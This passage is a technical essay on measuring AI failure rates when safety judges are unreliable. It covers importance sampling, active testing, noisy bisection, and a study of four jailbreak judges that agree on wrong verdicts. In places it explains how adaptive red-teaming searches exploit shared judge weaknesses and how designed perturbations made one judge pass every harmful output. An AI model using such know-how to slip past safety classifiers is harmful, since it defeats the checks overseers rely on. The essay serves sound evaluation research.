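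Suppose each input either always causes a failure or never does, and Q picks only the inputs that do, in proportion to their probability under P. Every test then finds a failure, and every weight equals the true failure rate, so a single test gives the exact rate. Building this Q requires already knowing where the failures are, but an approximation to it can still save many tests.

### The cross-entropy method

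The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in the late 1990s, builds such an approximation from the tests themselves. Kim and colleagues applied it to school mathematics problems made from templates, in which a program fills in the names and numbers. The program also computes each correct answer from a formula, so this oracle makes almost no mistakes. A "failure" means that a majority vote over K responses from the model gives the wrong answer. Their procedure has six steps:

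1. Start with a Q that gives every value of every variable in the template the same probability.
2. Draw a batch of problems from Q, run the model, and keep the problems it got wrong. If there are none, leave Q as it is and draw another batch.
3. For each value, such as the fraction 2/7, add up the importance weights of the failures that contain it and divide by the total weight of all failures. This gives the value's target probability.
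4. Move Q a tenth of the way towards the targets, and repeat from step 2 until there have been ten rounds.
5. Mix the final Q with P, so that a share λ of the tests comes from the original distribution.
6. Estimate the failure rate with the weighted formula, and compute a confidence interval from the spread of the weighted results.

The weights in step 3 stop the search from giving an area more tests just because it was already tested more. If a sampler in the example set each area's share of tests to its share of the latest flags, without weights, Area B would get 51% of the tests after one update, 88% after two and 96% after three. With the weights, its share would stay at 51%.

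The mixture in step 5 limits the damage from a bad Q. No weight can exceed 1/λ, so with λ at 0.1 a single failure counts for at most ten. Kim and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and got broadly similar results. The mixture protects against neglecting regions, but it doesn't distinguish real failures from false flags. If Q followed the flags in the example, Area B would still get 47% of the tests with λ at 0.1 and 28% with λ at 0.5.

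The reduction in tests varied widely. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, random sampling needed 156 times as many tests as the method to reach an equally narrow interval. When the majority vote used 4 responses instead of 16, random sampling needed only 6% more tests than the method on that template. No other combination of model and template reduced the number of tests by more than a factor of about 17, and some didn't reduce it at all.

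Kim and colleagues attribute the differences to how concentrated the failures are. In one case, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. A larger majority vote corrects occasional errors but not the inputs on which the model fails consistently, and Q can target those inputs.

Drawing inputs in proportion to their failure probability is ideal only when each input always fails or never fails. In the example, an evaluator who knows only the flagged rate of each area and allots tests to each in proportion to its share of the flags gets an estimate with exactly the same variance as random sampling. Allotting tests in proportion to the number of prompts in each area times the square root of its flagged rate would cut the variance by 41%.

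Kim and colleagues want to extend the approach to safety guardrails, where the oracle would usually be a fallible judge. On one template, two of their models had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. With the example's judge in place of the formula, the flagged rates would be 5.02% and 5.05%, and the difference would nearly disappear. In step 2, a model that never fails leaves Q unchanged if the oracle is exact, but a fallible judge would keep producing false flags, and Q would gradually concentrate on the inputs that provoke them.

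### Reweighting in active testing

Machine learning researchers arrived at similar weights while working on the problem of expensive test labels. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) start with a fixed pool of test inputs and a budget to label only some of them. An evaluator who picks the inputs on which a model is least certain will overestimate its average error, because those inputs tend to be harder. This bias does less harm in training, where it can partly cancel another bias. Kossen and colleagues suggest that earlier work may have neglected actively selecting test data because the weighting scheme that removes the bias was still new.

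The scheme adapts importance sampling to a pool from which the evaluator never draws the same input twice. If the pool has N inputs and the evaluator labels M of them, the m-th result gets the weight

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1]

where qₘ is the probability with which the sampler picked that input. Under random sampling, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1), the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. An input that the sampler favoured gets a smaller weight. Kossen and colleagues also give every input a minimum probability of selection, which keeps the weights bounded in the same way as Kim's mixture. On simpler image datasets the method needed about a quarter of the labels that random sampling needed, and on CIFAR-100, a harder one with 100 classes, about half.

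The analysis so far assumes that the labels are correct. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) reported that the error of individual runs sometimes spiked when the sampler selected an ambiguous or mislabelled input, because the noisy result enters the weighted average directly. In the example, suppose the sampler gives Area C only 50 of 1,000 tests. Each of those tests has a weight of 18, so each flag in Area C, correct or not, adds 1.8 percentage points to the estimated rate, and the evaluator could easily see none, one or two flags there.

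Their alternative fits a surrogate model to the labels and averages its predictions over the whole pool. If the surrogate is accurate, it smooths out random labelling errors. It would not remove an error that recurs throughout one area, because a model fitted to the flags in Area B would predict failures there.

More recent work applies active testing to language models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that the surrogate can be smaller than the model under test and needs no updating during the evaluation. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends active testing to tasks where the model writes its own answers, and reports an estimator that is unbiased in theory. That guarantee covers how inputs are selected, but it still depends on whoever or whatever grades the answers.

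### What the weights recover

Importance weights correct for the choice of inputs, but they don't correct wrong verdicts. Let V be the judge's verdict, 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass. When the evaluator draws inputs from Q, the average of V × P/Q equals the average of V under P, which is the flagged rate p. This calculation doesn't use the reference label.

In the example, a sampler that allots tests by share of flags would weight each result by 0.28 in Area A, 0.10 in Area B and 2.93 in Area C. The weighted flags contribute 1.05 percentage points from Area A, 3.00 from Area B and 1.80 from Area C, for a total of 5.85%. This is the flag rate the evaluator would have found by running all 100,000 prompts. The weights undo the sampling distortion that raised the flag rate from 5.85% to 35.2%, but the true failure rate is 1%. More tests will only narrow the interval around 5.85%. If the evaluator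 had reference labels for the same tests, the same weights would give 1%.

To apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the 5.85%, the evaluator needs the judge's error rates on the original distribution. Estimating them from the outputs the sampler chose gives a specificity of 0.67 instead of 0.95, because more than half of the non-failures in that set come from Area B. With a specificity of 0.67, the corrected failure rate is minus 48%, which is obviously wrong, but a milder distortion could pass unnoticed. To avoid this, the evaluator has to apply the importance weights to the reference labels as well.

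### The effect of many tries

Many red-teaming evaluations try each request several times and count a success if the judge flags any of the responses. This gives the judge many chances to be wrong. Suppose the system never fails, the judge has a false-positive rate of 5%, and its errors are independent. The chance that it passes all of n responses is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

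With a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false flag is 64% over 20 independent tries and 99.4% over 100. To keep that chance below 5%, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.26% for 20 tries and about 5 in a million for 10,000.

The false flags also hide the difference between systems. If a second system fails on 1% of tries, the chance of at least one real failure in 20 is 18%, compared with zero for the system that never fails. But the chance of at least one flag from the judge is 70% for the failing system and 64% for the other.

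If errors are persistent, the calculation changes in a way that depends on what triggers them. In the extreme case, the judge's verdict depends only on the request, and it wrongly flags every response to 5% of requests and no responses to the rest. Then only 5% of requests get a false flag, however many times the evaluator tries each one, but further tries on those requests will never show that the flag was wrong. If the error instead depends on the exact wording of a response, 20 different responses give the judge 20 chances to err, and the result is close to the independent case.

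The example lies in between. Suppose a chatbot never fails, but the judge falsely flags its responses at the same rates as before: 3.75% in Area A, 60% in Area B and 2% in Area C. The average is still 5%. After 20 responses per prompt, the judge has flagged at least one response for nearly every prompt in Area B, 53% of those in Area A and 33% of those in Area C. Across all prompts the share is 38%, well below 64%, because many of the false flags fall on the same prompts.

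This helps little in an adaptive search, which can change the prompt. If the search draws 20 prompts at random instead of 20 responses to one prompt, the chance of a false flag is 64% again, even if every error is persistent.

The risk of a false success also depends on which model picks the response. Chouldechova and colleagues compare evaluations in which a separate scoring model selects the most promising response with those in which the judge both selects the response and decides whether it succeeded. If the judge does both, any false flag among the 20 responses becomes a reported success. If a separate scorer makes the selection, the judge evaluates only one response, and the chance of a false flag falls back to 5% as long as the two models' errors are unrelated. A scorer that shared the judge's weaknesses would provide much less protection.

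### A test of four judges on attack outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 preprint, looked for these effects in real attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and two versions of Google's Gemma. The attacks used 100 harmful requests drawn at random from the 400 in HarmBench. They ranged from plain requests to methods that use a judge's score to guide the search.

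A judge called StrongREJECT scored every response. People then labelled only the responses it flagged, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and counted 3 or more as harmful. They judged whether the model had complied, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid others to label 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the paid assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

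Some of the study's figures conflict. It gives the total number of responses as both 6,642 and 6,442, but the two batches add up to 6,642. It also describes the harmful responses as 78% of the total, but its counts of 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless give 22%. The lower figure is almost certainly right. The number of responses reportedly fell with each step up the scale from 1 to 5, so the top three scores, which count as harmful, can't make up more than 60% of the total. On that figure of 22%, nearly four out of five of StrongREJECT's flags in this set were false.

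The study then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The paper gives their average accuracy as 53% in one passage and 57% in another, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied with the model that wrote the responses. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma.

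A different cutoff would not have helped much. JailJudge scored a random harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B above a random harmless one with a probability between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Random scores would give 0.5.

Correcting for precision also changed the ranking of the attacks. In one comparison, an attack that samples many responses had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack's outputs. This fits the calculation for many tries.

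The evidence that attacks learn to exploit a judge through its score is weaker. Human ratings of harm stayed flat as the attacks progressed, which could mean that the attacks were improving only the judges' scores. But those scores didn't rise consistently either, and they should have if the attacks were learning to exploit the judges. The filter also kept only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so even the early ones were unusually likely to be harmful, as the study acknowledges.

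The judges often agreed on the wrong verdict. For each type of request, the study scored agreement from 0, when the judges split evenly, to 1, when they all gave the same verdict. Several types scored close to 1 although the verdicts were mostly wrong. In another test, judges with an overall accuracy between 51% and 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of the responses that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors were independent, each judge would have been as accurate on those responses as it was overall.

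### Labelling only what a judge has flagged

The study filters out obvious cases because most attempts end in a refusal, and labelling them all would waste most of the budget. But the filter lowers the judges' measured accuracy below what it would be on an ordinary sample.

The example's judge gives the right verdict on 95% of all 100,000 prompts. But if someone built a test from only the outputs it flagged, with equal numbers of real failures and false flags, an identical judge would flag everything and score exactly 50%. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found that a dedicated safety classifier had a sensitivity of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835 on 596 human-labelled outputs from HarmBench's validation set, which is closer to an ordinary test.

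The filter explains only part of the result. A second judge with the same sensitivity and specificity as the example's judge, but with independent errors, would score 92.5% on the same filtered and balanced set. Four other judges scored close to 50% on StrongREJECT's flags, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as StrongREJECT. The study is therefore better evidence that safety judges share weaknesses than that they are useless on the full range of outputs. Shared weaknesses also matter most for an adaptive search, because the search moves toward the outputs that expose them.

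The filter also hides the failures that the judge misses. If the evaluator in the example labelled all 5,850 flagged outputs, they would find 900 real failures and estimate a failure rate of 0.9%. If the judge's sensitivity were only 0.5, the evaluator would find 500 failures by the same procedure and estimate a rate of 0.5%, and nothing in the labels would show that half the failures were missing. The evaluator can discover this only with reference labels for some of the outputs that the judge passed.

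A judge can miss many failures. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), small changes to model outputs that didn't affect their harmfulness raised one judge's rate of missed failures by as much as 0.24. The same increase in the example would lower the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.66 and hide another 240 failures. When the changes were designed to deceive the judge, it passed every output in one test. An attack or a model that happens to produce outputs in a style that makes the judge miss failures could therefore look much less dangerous than it is.

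### How far the proposed remedies help

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision. With one try per input, the product is the rate of correctly flagged failures, θs. In the example, 5.85% times 15.4% is 0.9%, which is much closer to the true failure rate than 5.85% but still leaves out the 100 missed failures.

The correction is less reliable when an attack produces several flagged responses to the same request. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five flagged responses is a real failure is 71%, but the correction multiplies by precision and gives 22%. An attack that makes many attempts tends to produce more flagged responses per request, so the correction may lower its score too much. The change in ranking shows that the first flag is poor evidence of a successful attack, but not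 that heavy sampling produces fewer real failures than other methods.

The study also recommends collecting several flagged responses for each type of request instead of stopping at the first. If the errors were independent, ten flagged responses would have an 81% chance of including at least one real failure, given the example's precision of 15.4%. But suppose the sampler picks an area in proportion to its flags and collects all ten responses from there. It picks Area A only 18% of the time, and the other areas contain no failures, so the chance is at most 18%, barely more than the 15.4% for a single flagged response.

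Defining success as a minimum number of flags could even make matters worse. If the evaluator required at least five flags in 20 tests, Area B would almost always qualify, while Area A would qualify only 41% of the time. Several flagged responses are most useful when a person labels them, because that person would quickly see that everything from Area B was harmless.

Another proposal is to restrict the evaluation to requests that judges handle well. Keeping the 41 easiest of the 100 types of request raised average accuracy to 70%. These types were chosen by judge accuracy on the same labelled data, so part of the improvement is probably due to chance. Even if all of it is real, the judges would still be wrong on three in ten outputs of a balanced set. The restriction also changes what the evaluation measures. If judges find subtle propaganda harder to recognise than explicit violence, as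 the study suggests, a benchmark without the hard cases would be a poor test of whether a system produces propaganda.

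## Finding a failure boundary from noisy answers

Some failures begin when a setting passes a certain point. A chatbot may refuse a harmful request sent alone but answer it when enough harmless text comes first, and a driving system may brake in time until the rain gets too heavy. If the system fails at every setting above that point and at none below it, the tester doesn't have to sample the whole scale. Each verdict shows whether to test a higher or lower setting next, though a wrong verdict sends the search in the wrong direction.

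Suppose the evaluator in the example takes a request from Area A that the chatbot normally refuses and puts harmless text before it. The text can have any of 1,024 lengths. The chatbot fails at some boundary length and at every longer one, but the evaluator does not know the boundary.

### How one wrong answer ruins bisection

With a perfect oracle, the evaluator could use ordinary bisection. They would test length 512 first. A failure there means the boundary is at 512 or below, and a pass means it is above 512, so one test eliminates half the lengths. After ten tests, only one length remains.

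Responses near a boundary are probably harder to judge than average. Suppose the judge is wrong 20% of the time on both failures and non-failures, and its errors are independent. The chance that ten verdicts are all correct is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Bisection cannot recover from an error by the judge. If the boundary is at 300 and the judge wrongly passes the response at 512, the search discards every length up to 512. All the remaining lengths cause failures, so the judge flags the next nine responses if it makes no more mistakes, and the search ends at 513. Nine flags in a row suggest an earlier mistake, but bisection never returns to a length it has discarded.

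### Probabilistic bisection

Probabilistic bisection, which Horstein proposed in 1963, never discards a length completely. It has four steps:

1. Give every length the same probability of being the boundary, 1/1,024.
2. Test the median, the length with half of the probability at or below it.
3. Update by Bayes' rule. Multiply the probability of every boundary that agrees with the verdict by 0.8 and the probability of every other boundary by 0.2, then rescale so that the total is one.
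4. Repeat from step 2 until the tests run out, and report the final median.

The median splits the probability in half, so rescaling doubles the factors from 0.8 and 0.2 to 1.6 and 0.4. Suppose the judge flags the response at 512 and then passes the one at 320.

| Position of the boundary | Start | After a flag at 512 | After a pass at 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 320 | 31.25% | 50% | 20% |
| 321 to 512 | 18.75% | 30% | 48% |
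| 513 to 1,024 | 50% | 20% | 32% |
| Next test | 512 | 320 | 440 |

If the judge also passes the response at 440, the probability that the boundary is above 512 rises to 51%, and the next test is at 524. The two passes now outweigh the flag at 512, so the search can recover if that flag was wrong.

Castro and Nowak, in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, report that this method seems to work extremely well in practice but is hard to analyse. Their guarantees are for a variant by Burnashev and Zigangirov, which tests only points on a fixed grid and updates as if the judge were less reliable than it is. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time, the average distance between the estimate and the true boundary after n tests is at most 2 × 0.9^(n/2), as a fraction of the scale. By that formula, about 145 tests are enough to bring the average error within one part in 1,024. With tests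 at random points, the error would shrink only in proportion to 1/n.

### What each answer is worth

Information theory gives a much lower figure than 145. Picking one of 1,024 lengths takes ten bits of information, and an answer that is always right supplies one bit. An error rate of p reduces this by

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(0.2) is 0.72 bits, so each verdict provides at most 0.28 bits, and the search needs about 36 verdicts to gain ten bits. If the judge were as accurate near the boundary as it is on average, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, each verdict could provide up to 0.62 bits and the search would need about 16 verdicts.

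The evaluator also has to pay for confidence in the answer. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, show that finding one of n positions with a probability of error δ takes, on average, about

(1 − δ) log₂ n / (1 − H(p)) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / [(1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)]

tests, and that no method can do substantially better when n is large. With 1,024 lengths and a 5% chance of error, the two terms are 34 and 7, for a total of 41. Reducing the chance of error to 0.1% raises the total to about 53. The formula leaves out smaller terms that still matter at this size. An older bound by Burnashev and Zigangirov, which has no such omission, promises an average of at most 59 tests for a 5% chance of error.

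*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) explains where the factor (1 − δ) comes from. A method that is allowed to be wrong 5% of the time (δ = 0.05) can skip the search in nearly 5% of cases and give an arbitrary answer, which reduces the average number of tests. An evaluator would have no reason to do this in practice.

The obvious alternative is ordinary bisection with a majority vote at each length. To keep the overall chance of error below 5%, the evaluator needs 15 verdicts at each of the ten lengths, or 150 in all. Stopping at each length as soon as one verdict leads the other by four reduces the total to about 67 on average. At this scale, that is only slightly more than the 59 verdicts given by the older bound for the cleverer search.

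The gap widens on longer scales. In Gretta and Price's experiments with a billion positions, repetition needed 2.3 times as many samples as their method. Two earlier algorithms by Karp and Kleinberg have better theoretical growth rates than repetition, but Gretta and Price estimate that the better of the two would outperform it only with more than 10^(10¹¹) positions.

Adaptive search also makes it easy to get the statistics wrong. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, found a flaw in a well-known proof from 2008. The proof counted the wrong answers in a group of tests on one side of the boundary as if the group were a fixed sample. Each answer's error is independent, but earlier answers determine where later tests go and so affect which tests end up in the group. Dereniowski and colleagues give a corrected method that needs log₂ n/(1 − H(p)) tests plus lower-order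 terms, even in the worst case.

### When the noise is unknown or grows near the boundary

So far the judge has had the same known error rate at every length, and the chatbot has switched abruptly from never failing to always failing. Real systems often change gradually, so runs just below and just above a boundary look almost the same. Gretta and Price give the example of the LD50, the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. Doses close to the LD50 kill close to half, so a single death or survival is very weak evidence of which side of it a dose is on.

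The method requires only that the flag rate never falls as the setting rises. The evaluator picks a target flag rate τ and a tolerance ε, and the method finds a place where the flag rate is within ε of the target or jumps across it. When ε is small and the number of settings n is large, this takes about 2τ(1 − τ) ln n/ε² tests.

The method starts with probabilistic bisection, as if every flag rate were either τ − ε or τ + ε. The probabilities may never settle on one position, because many positions near the boundary behave alike. But the search provably runs a minimum share of its tests at acceptable positions. The method therefore sorts the tested positions, picks a few at regular intervals, and runs a slower search on those.

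Suppose the evaluator wants to find the length at which the chatbot starts to fail on more than 5% of runs. With its average error rates, the judge would flag 9.25% of runs at that length. Finding this boundary to within two percentage points takes about 2,900 verdicts, or about 1,200 reference labels for an equivalent tolerance. Both numbers are far above 36 because the outcomes on the two sides of a 5% boundary hardly differ.

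The method depends on the flag rate rising with the setting. If the judge misses more failures as responses get longer, the flag rate could fall while the true failure rate rises, and the search's guarantee would no longer hold.

Knowing the curve's shape can save many tests. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) gives an example in which the flag probability follows an S-shaped logistic curve. The learner finds the steep part by bisection with repeated queries and then needs only a constant number of extra labels. Random sampling can need exponentially more labels.

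### Noise conditions for general classifiers

Most failure regions depend on more than one setting. Mapping them is an active learning problem, in which the learner trains a classifier to predict the oracle's verdict on any input. Let η(x) be the probability that the oracle flags input x. The best possible classifier predicts a flag wherever η(x) is at least one half. A learner's excess error is its error rate minus that of the best classifier, both measured against the oracle's verdicts.

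The number of labels a learner needs depends heavily on where the oracle is noisy. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) compares several assumptions about this noise. The strictest one that still allows noise is bounded noise, or Massart noise, which requires the oracle's error rate to be at most some constant β < 1/2 at every input. The judge that errs 20% of the time meets this condition.

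Under Tsybakov noise, the error rate can approach one half, but only on a limited share of inputs. The share of inputs with η(x) within γ of one half can be at most a constant times γ^(α/(1−α)), where α lies between 0 and 1. When α is one half, halving γ halves this bound.

Both conditions assume that the best possible classifier is among the learner's candidates. The agnostic case requires only that some candidate disagrees with the oracle on at most a fraction ν of inputs, and these disagreements may all fall in one region. This case is probably the most realistic description of a language-model judge.

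Castro and Nowak work out how much adaptive testing helps when the failure region is everything above a threshold. They describe the noise with a number κ, such that close to the threshold, η differs from one half by at least a constant times the distance to the threshold raised to the power κ − 1. If κ is 1, the flag probability jumps across one half, which is bounded noise. If κ is 2, it can cross in a straight line, and for higher values it can be nearly flat near the threshold. For κ above 1, the best guaranteed excess error after n labels shrinks like n^(−κ/(2κ−2)) with adaptive tests and n^(−κ/(2κ−1)) with tests chosen in advance. The following table gives the number of labels needed for an excess error of 0.001, ignoring constants.

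| κ | Flag probability near the threshold | Adaptive tests | Tests chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Steep | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | Straight line | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 3 | Nearly flat | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Very large | Flat | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

An estimated threshold can have a small excess error and still be imprecise. When κ is 2, excess error grows with the square of the distance between the estimated and true thresholds. If the flag probability rises by one percentage point for every 1% of the scale, an excess error of 0.001 means the estimate is off by about 3% of the scale.

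To approach these rates, Castro and Nowak run the grid search described above. Queries at a grid point almost exactly on the threshold would return answers no better than coin flips, so they divide the budget among three slightly shifted grids, at most one of which can have such a point.

The learner may not know how noisy the oracle is. *Noise-adaptive Margin-based Active Learning and Lower Bounds under Tsybakov Noise Condition* (Wang and Singh, 2016) gives a method that works without this knowledge when the boundary is a flat plane through the centre of the input space. The method divides a fixed budget evenly into rounds. Each round labels only inputs in a band around the current estimate of the boundary, then fits a new estimate and narrows the band. The band may eventually become too narrow for the noise level, and the search can then lose the true boundary. But by that point each round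 can move the estimate only slightly, so the final error still shrinks at the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Finding a failure to start from

Bisection easily finds a single threshold because the tester knows that failures lie above it. If the failures occupy an interval in the middle of the scale, a tester who has seen only passes can't tell which side of a tested point to search. Hanneke and Yang note that even without noise, learning an interval to within error ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels in the worst case, about as many as random sampling. For a threshold, the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

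*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) reports a similar query requirement for flat boundaries in many dimensions when inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. If the smaller side of the boundary holds a share p of the inputs, the learner may need about 1/p queries to find it. Without noise, the learner could avoid this search by querying extreme inputs, far from anything that normally occurs, but even an exponentially small amount of noise rules this out. Extreme inputs are so rare that an oracle could be wrong about all of them and still have a very low average error rate. Adversarial testers often send strange inputs, so a judge's low average error rate is weak evidence that its verdicts on those inputs are correct.

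### The coin-flip limit

Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that without a noise condition, every active learner needs on the order of 1/ε² labels. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) explains the argument using a problem with only one input. The oracle flags that input with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε, and the learner has to decide which.

This is the same as working out which way a coin is biased. The average of n flips has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, which has to be smaller than ε, so n has to grow like 1/ε². When ε is 0.01, the learner needs about 6,800 flips to be right 95% of the time, and when ε is 0.001, it needs about 680,000. Choosing inputs cleverly can't reduce these numbers, because there is only one input to query.

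The agnostic case has a related limit. Let ν be the rate at which the best threshold classifier disagrees with the oracle, and let ε be the additional error the learner will accept. When ε is smaller than ν, Hanneke and Yang's bounds imply that active learning needs on the order of ν²/ε² labels, compared with ν/ε² for random sampling. If ν is 10% and ε is one percentage point, these are 100 and 1,000 labels before constants. Active learning reduces the number by a factor of ten in this example, but halving ε still quadruples it.

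A learner can waste most of its budget on such coin flips. A common strategy is to query the inputs whose labels are most uncertain, but Zhu and Nowak prove that this can keep the learner querying inputs with η close to one half, where a wrong classification hardly matters. In the running example, such a learner would favor Area B, because the judge flags 60% of the prompts there, which is much closer to one half than the 21% in Area A or the 2% in Area C.

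Zhu and Nowak solve this by letting the classifier abstain, with a penalty just below that of a random guess. Their algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for η at each input. If the whole range is close to one half, the classifier abstains and the learner requests no label. The learner also requests no label if the range lies entirely above or below one half, because the best prediction is then clear. The number of labels grows only with a power of the logarithm of 1/ε, even without a noise condition. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) still describes exponential savings as impossible in general for learners that can't abstain.

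### Splitting hypotheses and the EC2 algorithm

Bisection also generalizes to an arbitrary list of hypotheses about when a system fails. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analyses a greedy method that always picks the query that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly, then discards those inconsistent with the answer. Without noise, and under certain geometric conditions, this finds the correct one of N hypotheses in a constant times log N queries. However, a single wrong answer makes the method discard the correct hypothesis permanently.

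Repeating each query reduces errors, but in Nowak's analysis it multiplies the number of queries by a logarithmic factor. His better method works like probabilistic bisection, lowering the weight of hypotheses inconsistent with an answer instead of deleting them. It assumes that the error rate is below one half for every query and that repeating a query gives an independent answer.

When errors are persistent, a designer could treat every combination of a hypothesis and a pattern of judge errors as a separate hypothesis, and split this longer list. But the greedy method can then choose a test that gives no information about the cause of the failures. Suppose there is an 80% probability that long prompts cause the failures and a 20% probability that rare languages do. One possible test is a long prompt in English, on which the judge is right 80% of the time. Another is a prompt on which the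 judge's verdict is a coin flip under either explanation. The judge would flag the first with a probability of 68% and the second with a probability of 50%. The greedy method chooses the second because its split is more even.

Golovin, Krause and Ray introduced the EC2 (equivalence class edge cutting) algorithm in 2010 to avoid this. It puts error patterns with the same explanation into one class and draws an edge between every two patterns from different classes, weighted by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out the pattern at either end. EC2 picks the test that cuts the most weight on average, and telling apart two error patterns with the same explanation adds nothing to this total.

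In the example, the edges have a total weight of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The long English prompt cuts an average weight of 0.134 and the coin flip cuts 0.12, so EC2 chooses the useful test. The difference is small because even a coin flip rules out half of the patterns in each class. To use EC2, the evaluator must also state in advance how likely each pattern of errors is, which is hard for a language-model judge.

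### Oracles that can abstain

A judge may be more useful if it can answer "unsure". *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016) studies a labeller that sometimes gives a wrong label or declines to give one. If the labeller declines more often near the boundary, the learner can use the refusals alone to move towards it.

Letting the labeller decline to answer can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose the chance of getting a label is proportional to the distance from the boundary. The learner can then locate the boundary to within ε in roughly 1/ε queries, or about 1,000 for a precision of 0.001. If the labeller always answered, and its error rate approached one half at the same pace, Castro and Nowak's rate would imply about a million queries. The algorithm doesn't need to know the noise or refusal rates in advance.

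Searching near inputs that the labeller declines to label helps find the boundary only if the labeller declines because those inputs are close to it. A judge that answers "unsure" whenever a response mentions medicine would lead the search towards medical prompts, regardless of where the boundary was.

### Pairing a weak labeller with a strong one

The methods so far use one oracle. If an evaluator can also get reference labels, the judge is a weak labeller and the source of the reference labels is a strong one. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (2015) suggests a way to combine them. The learner keeps a set of plausible classifiers and needs a label only for inputs on which they disagree. For each of these inputs, a second model, the difference classifier, predicts whether the two labellers would give different answers. The learner queries the strong labeller if it predicts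 a difference and the weak one otherwise.

An ordinary difference classifier would make the method converge to the wrong answer, because each difference it misses puts a wrong label from the judge into the training data. The method sets a hard limit on the share of missed differences and, within that limit, is designed to send as few inputs as possible to the strong labeller. To use fewer reference labels, it trains the difference classifier only on the region where the plausible classifiers still disagree, and trains a new one as that region shrinks.

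In the running example, a simple difference classifier might learn to send all of Area B for reference labels. This would correct 3,000 of the judge's 5,050 errors by auditing 5% of the prompts. The other 2,050 errors, in Areas A and C, would still affect about 2% of all prompts, twice the true failure rate. The evaluator would therefore need a finer difference classifier before they could trust the map.

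The method doesn't always save reference labels. If the judge errs mainly near the boundary, the savings are largest at the start and disappear as the search approaches it. In the worst case, the method needs the same order of magnitude of strong labels as a learner that uses only strong labels. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) similarly assumes that errors become more likely as inputs become more ambiguous, and uses this to assign queries among several labellers. That assumption would not help in Area B if the judge were confident that the stories were harmful.

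### Where the judge is wrong more than half the time

A method that consults only the judge looks for where the judge's flag rate crosses some level. If the judge is right more often than not on both sides of the true boundary, the 50% crossing is in the right place. But suppose the evaluator gradually rewrites a harmless request as fiction, and the flag rate rises from 2%, as in Area C, to 60%, as in Area B. Probabilistic bisection will find a boundary where the flag rate passes 50%, even though the chatbot never fails.

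The search will also become very confident. With an assumed error rate of 20%, each flag multiplies the odds of a real failure by four and each pass divides them by four. If the judge flags 60 of 100 stories, the verdicts together multiply the odds by 4²⁰, or about a trillion. More verdicts increase this false confidence. If the judge instead misses most failures of a certain kind, the search makes the opposite and more dangerous error of placing the boundary too high or finding none.

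A judge that is wrong less than half the time may still be too unreliable if its errors cluster. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal, 2017) cites an older result that no search strategy can guarantee finding the target if a third or more of all answers may be wrong and the errors can come at the worst possible moments.

The weak-and-strong method can avoid the false boundary because it buys some reference labels in the region where it is searching.

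## Asking again, asking another judge, or testing a new input

An evaluator with a budget of 100,000 judge calls could get one verdict on each of 100,000 outputs, or five verdicts on each of 20,000. The five verdicts could come from the same judge or from five different judges. Repeated calls to one judge average out its random errors, and a different judge may not share its systematic errors, but each extra verdict on an old output leaves one fewer call for testing a new input.

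### What a majority vote can correct

Suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of calls and its errors are independent. A majority of three verdicts is wrong if at least two of them are, which has a probability of

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

For a majority of five, the probability is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

Voting helps only on outputs that the judge gets right in more than half of its calls. Suppose the judge flags each harmless story in Area B in 60% of calls. A majority vote of five calls then flags a story 68% of the time, because voting makes the judge's usual answer more likely, and that answer is wrong here.

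| Calls per output | Error rate, independent errors | Error rate, half of the errors persistent | Error rate, Area B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 68.3% |
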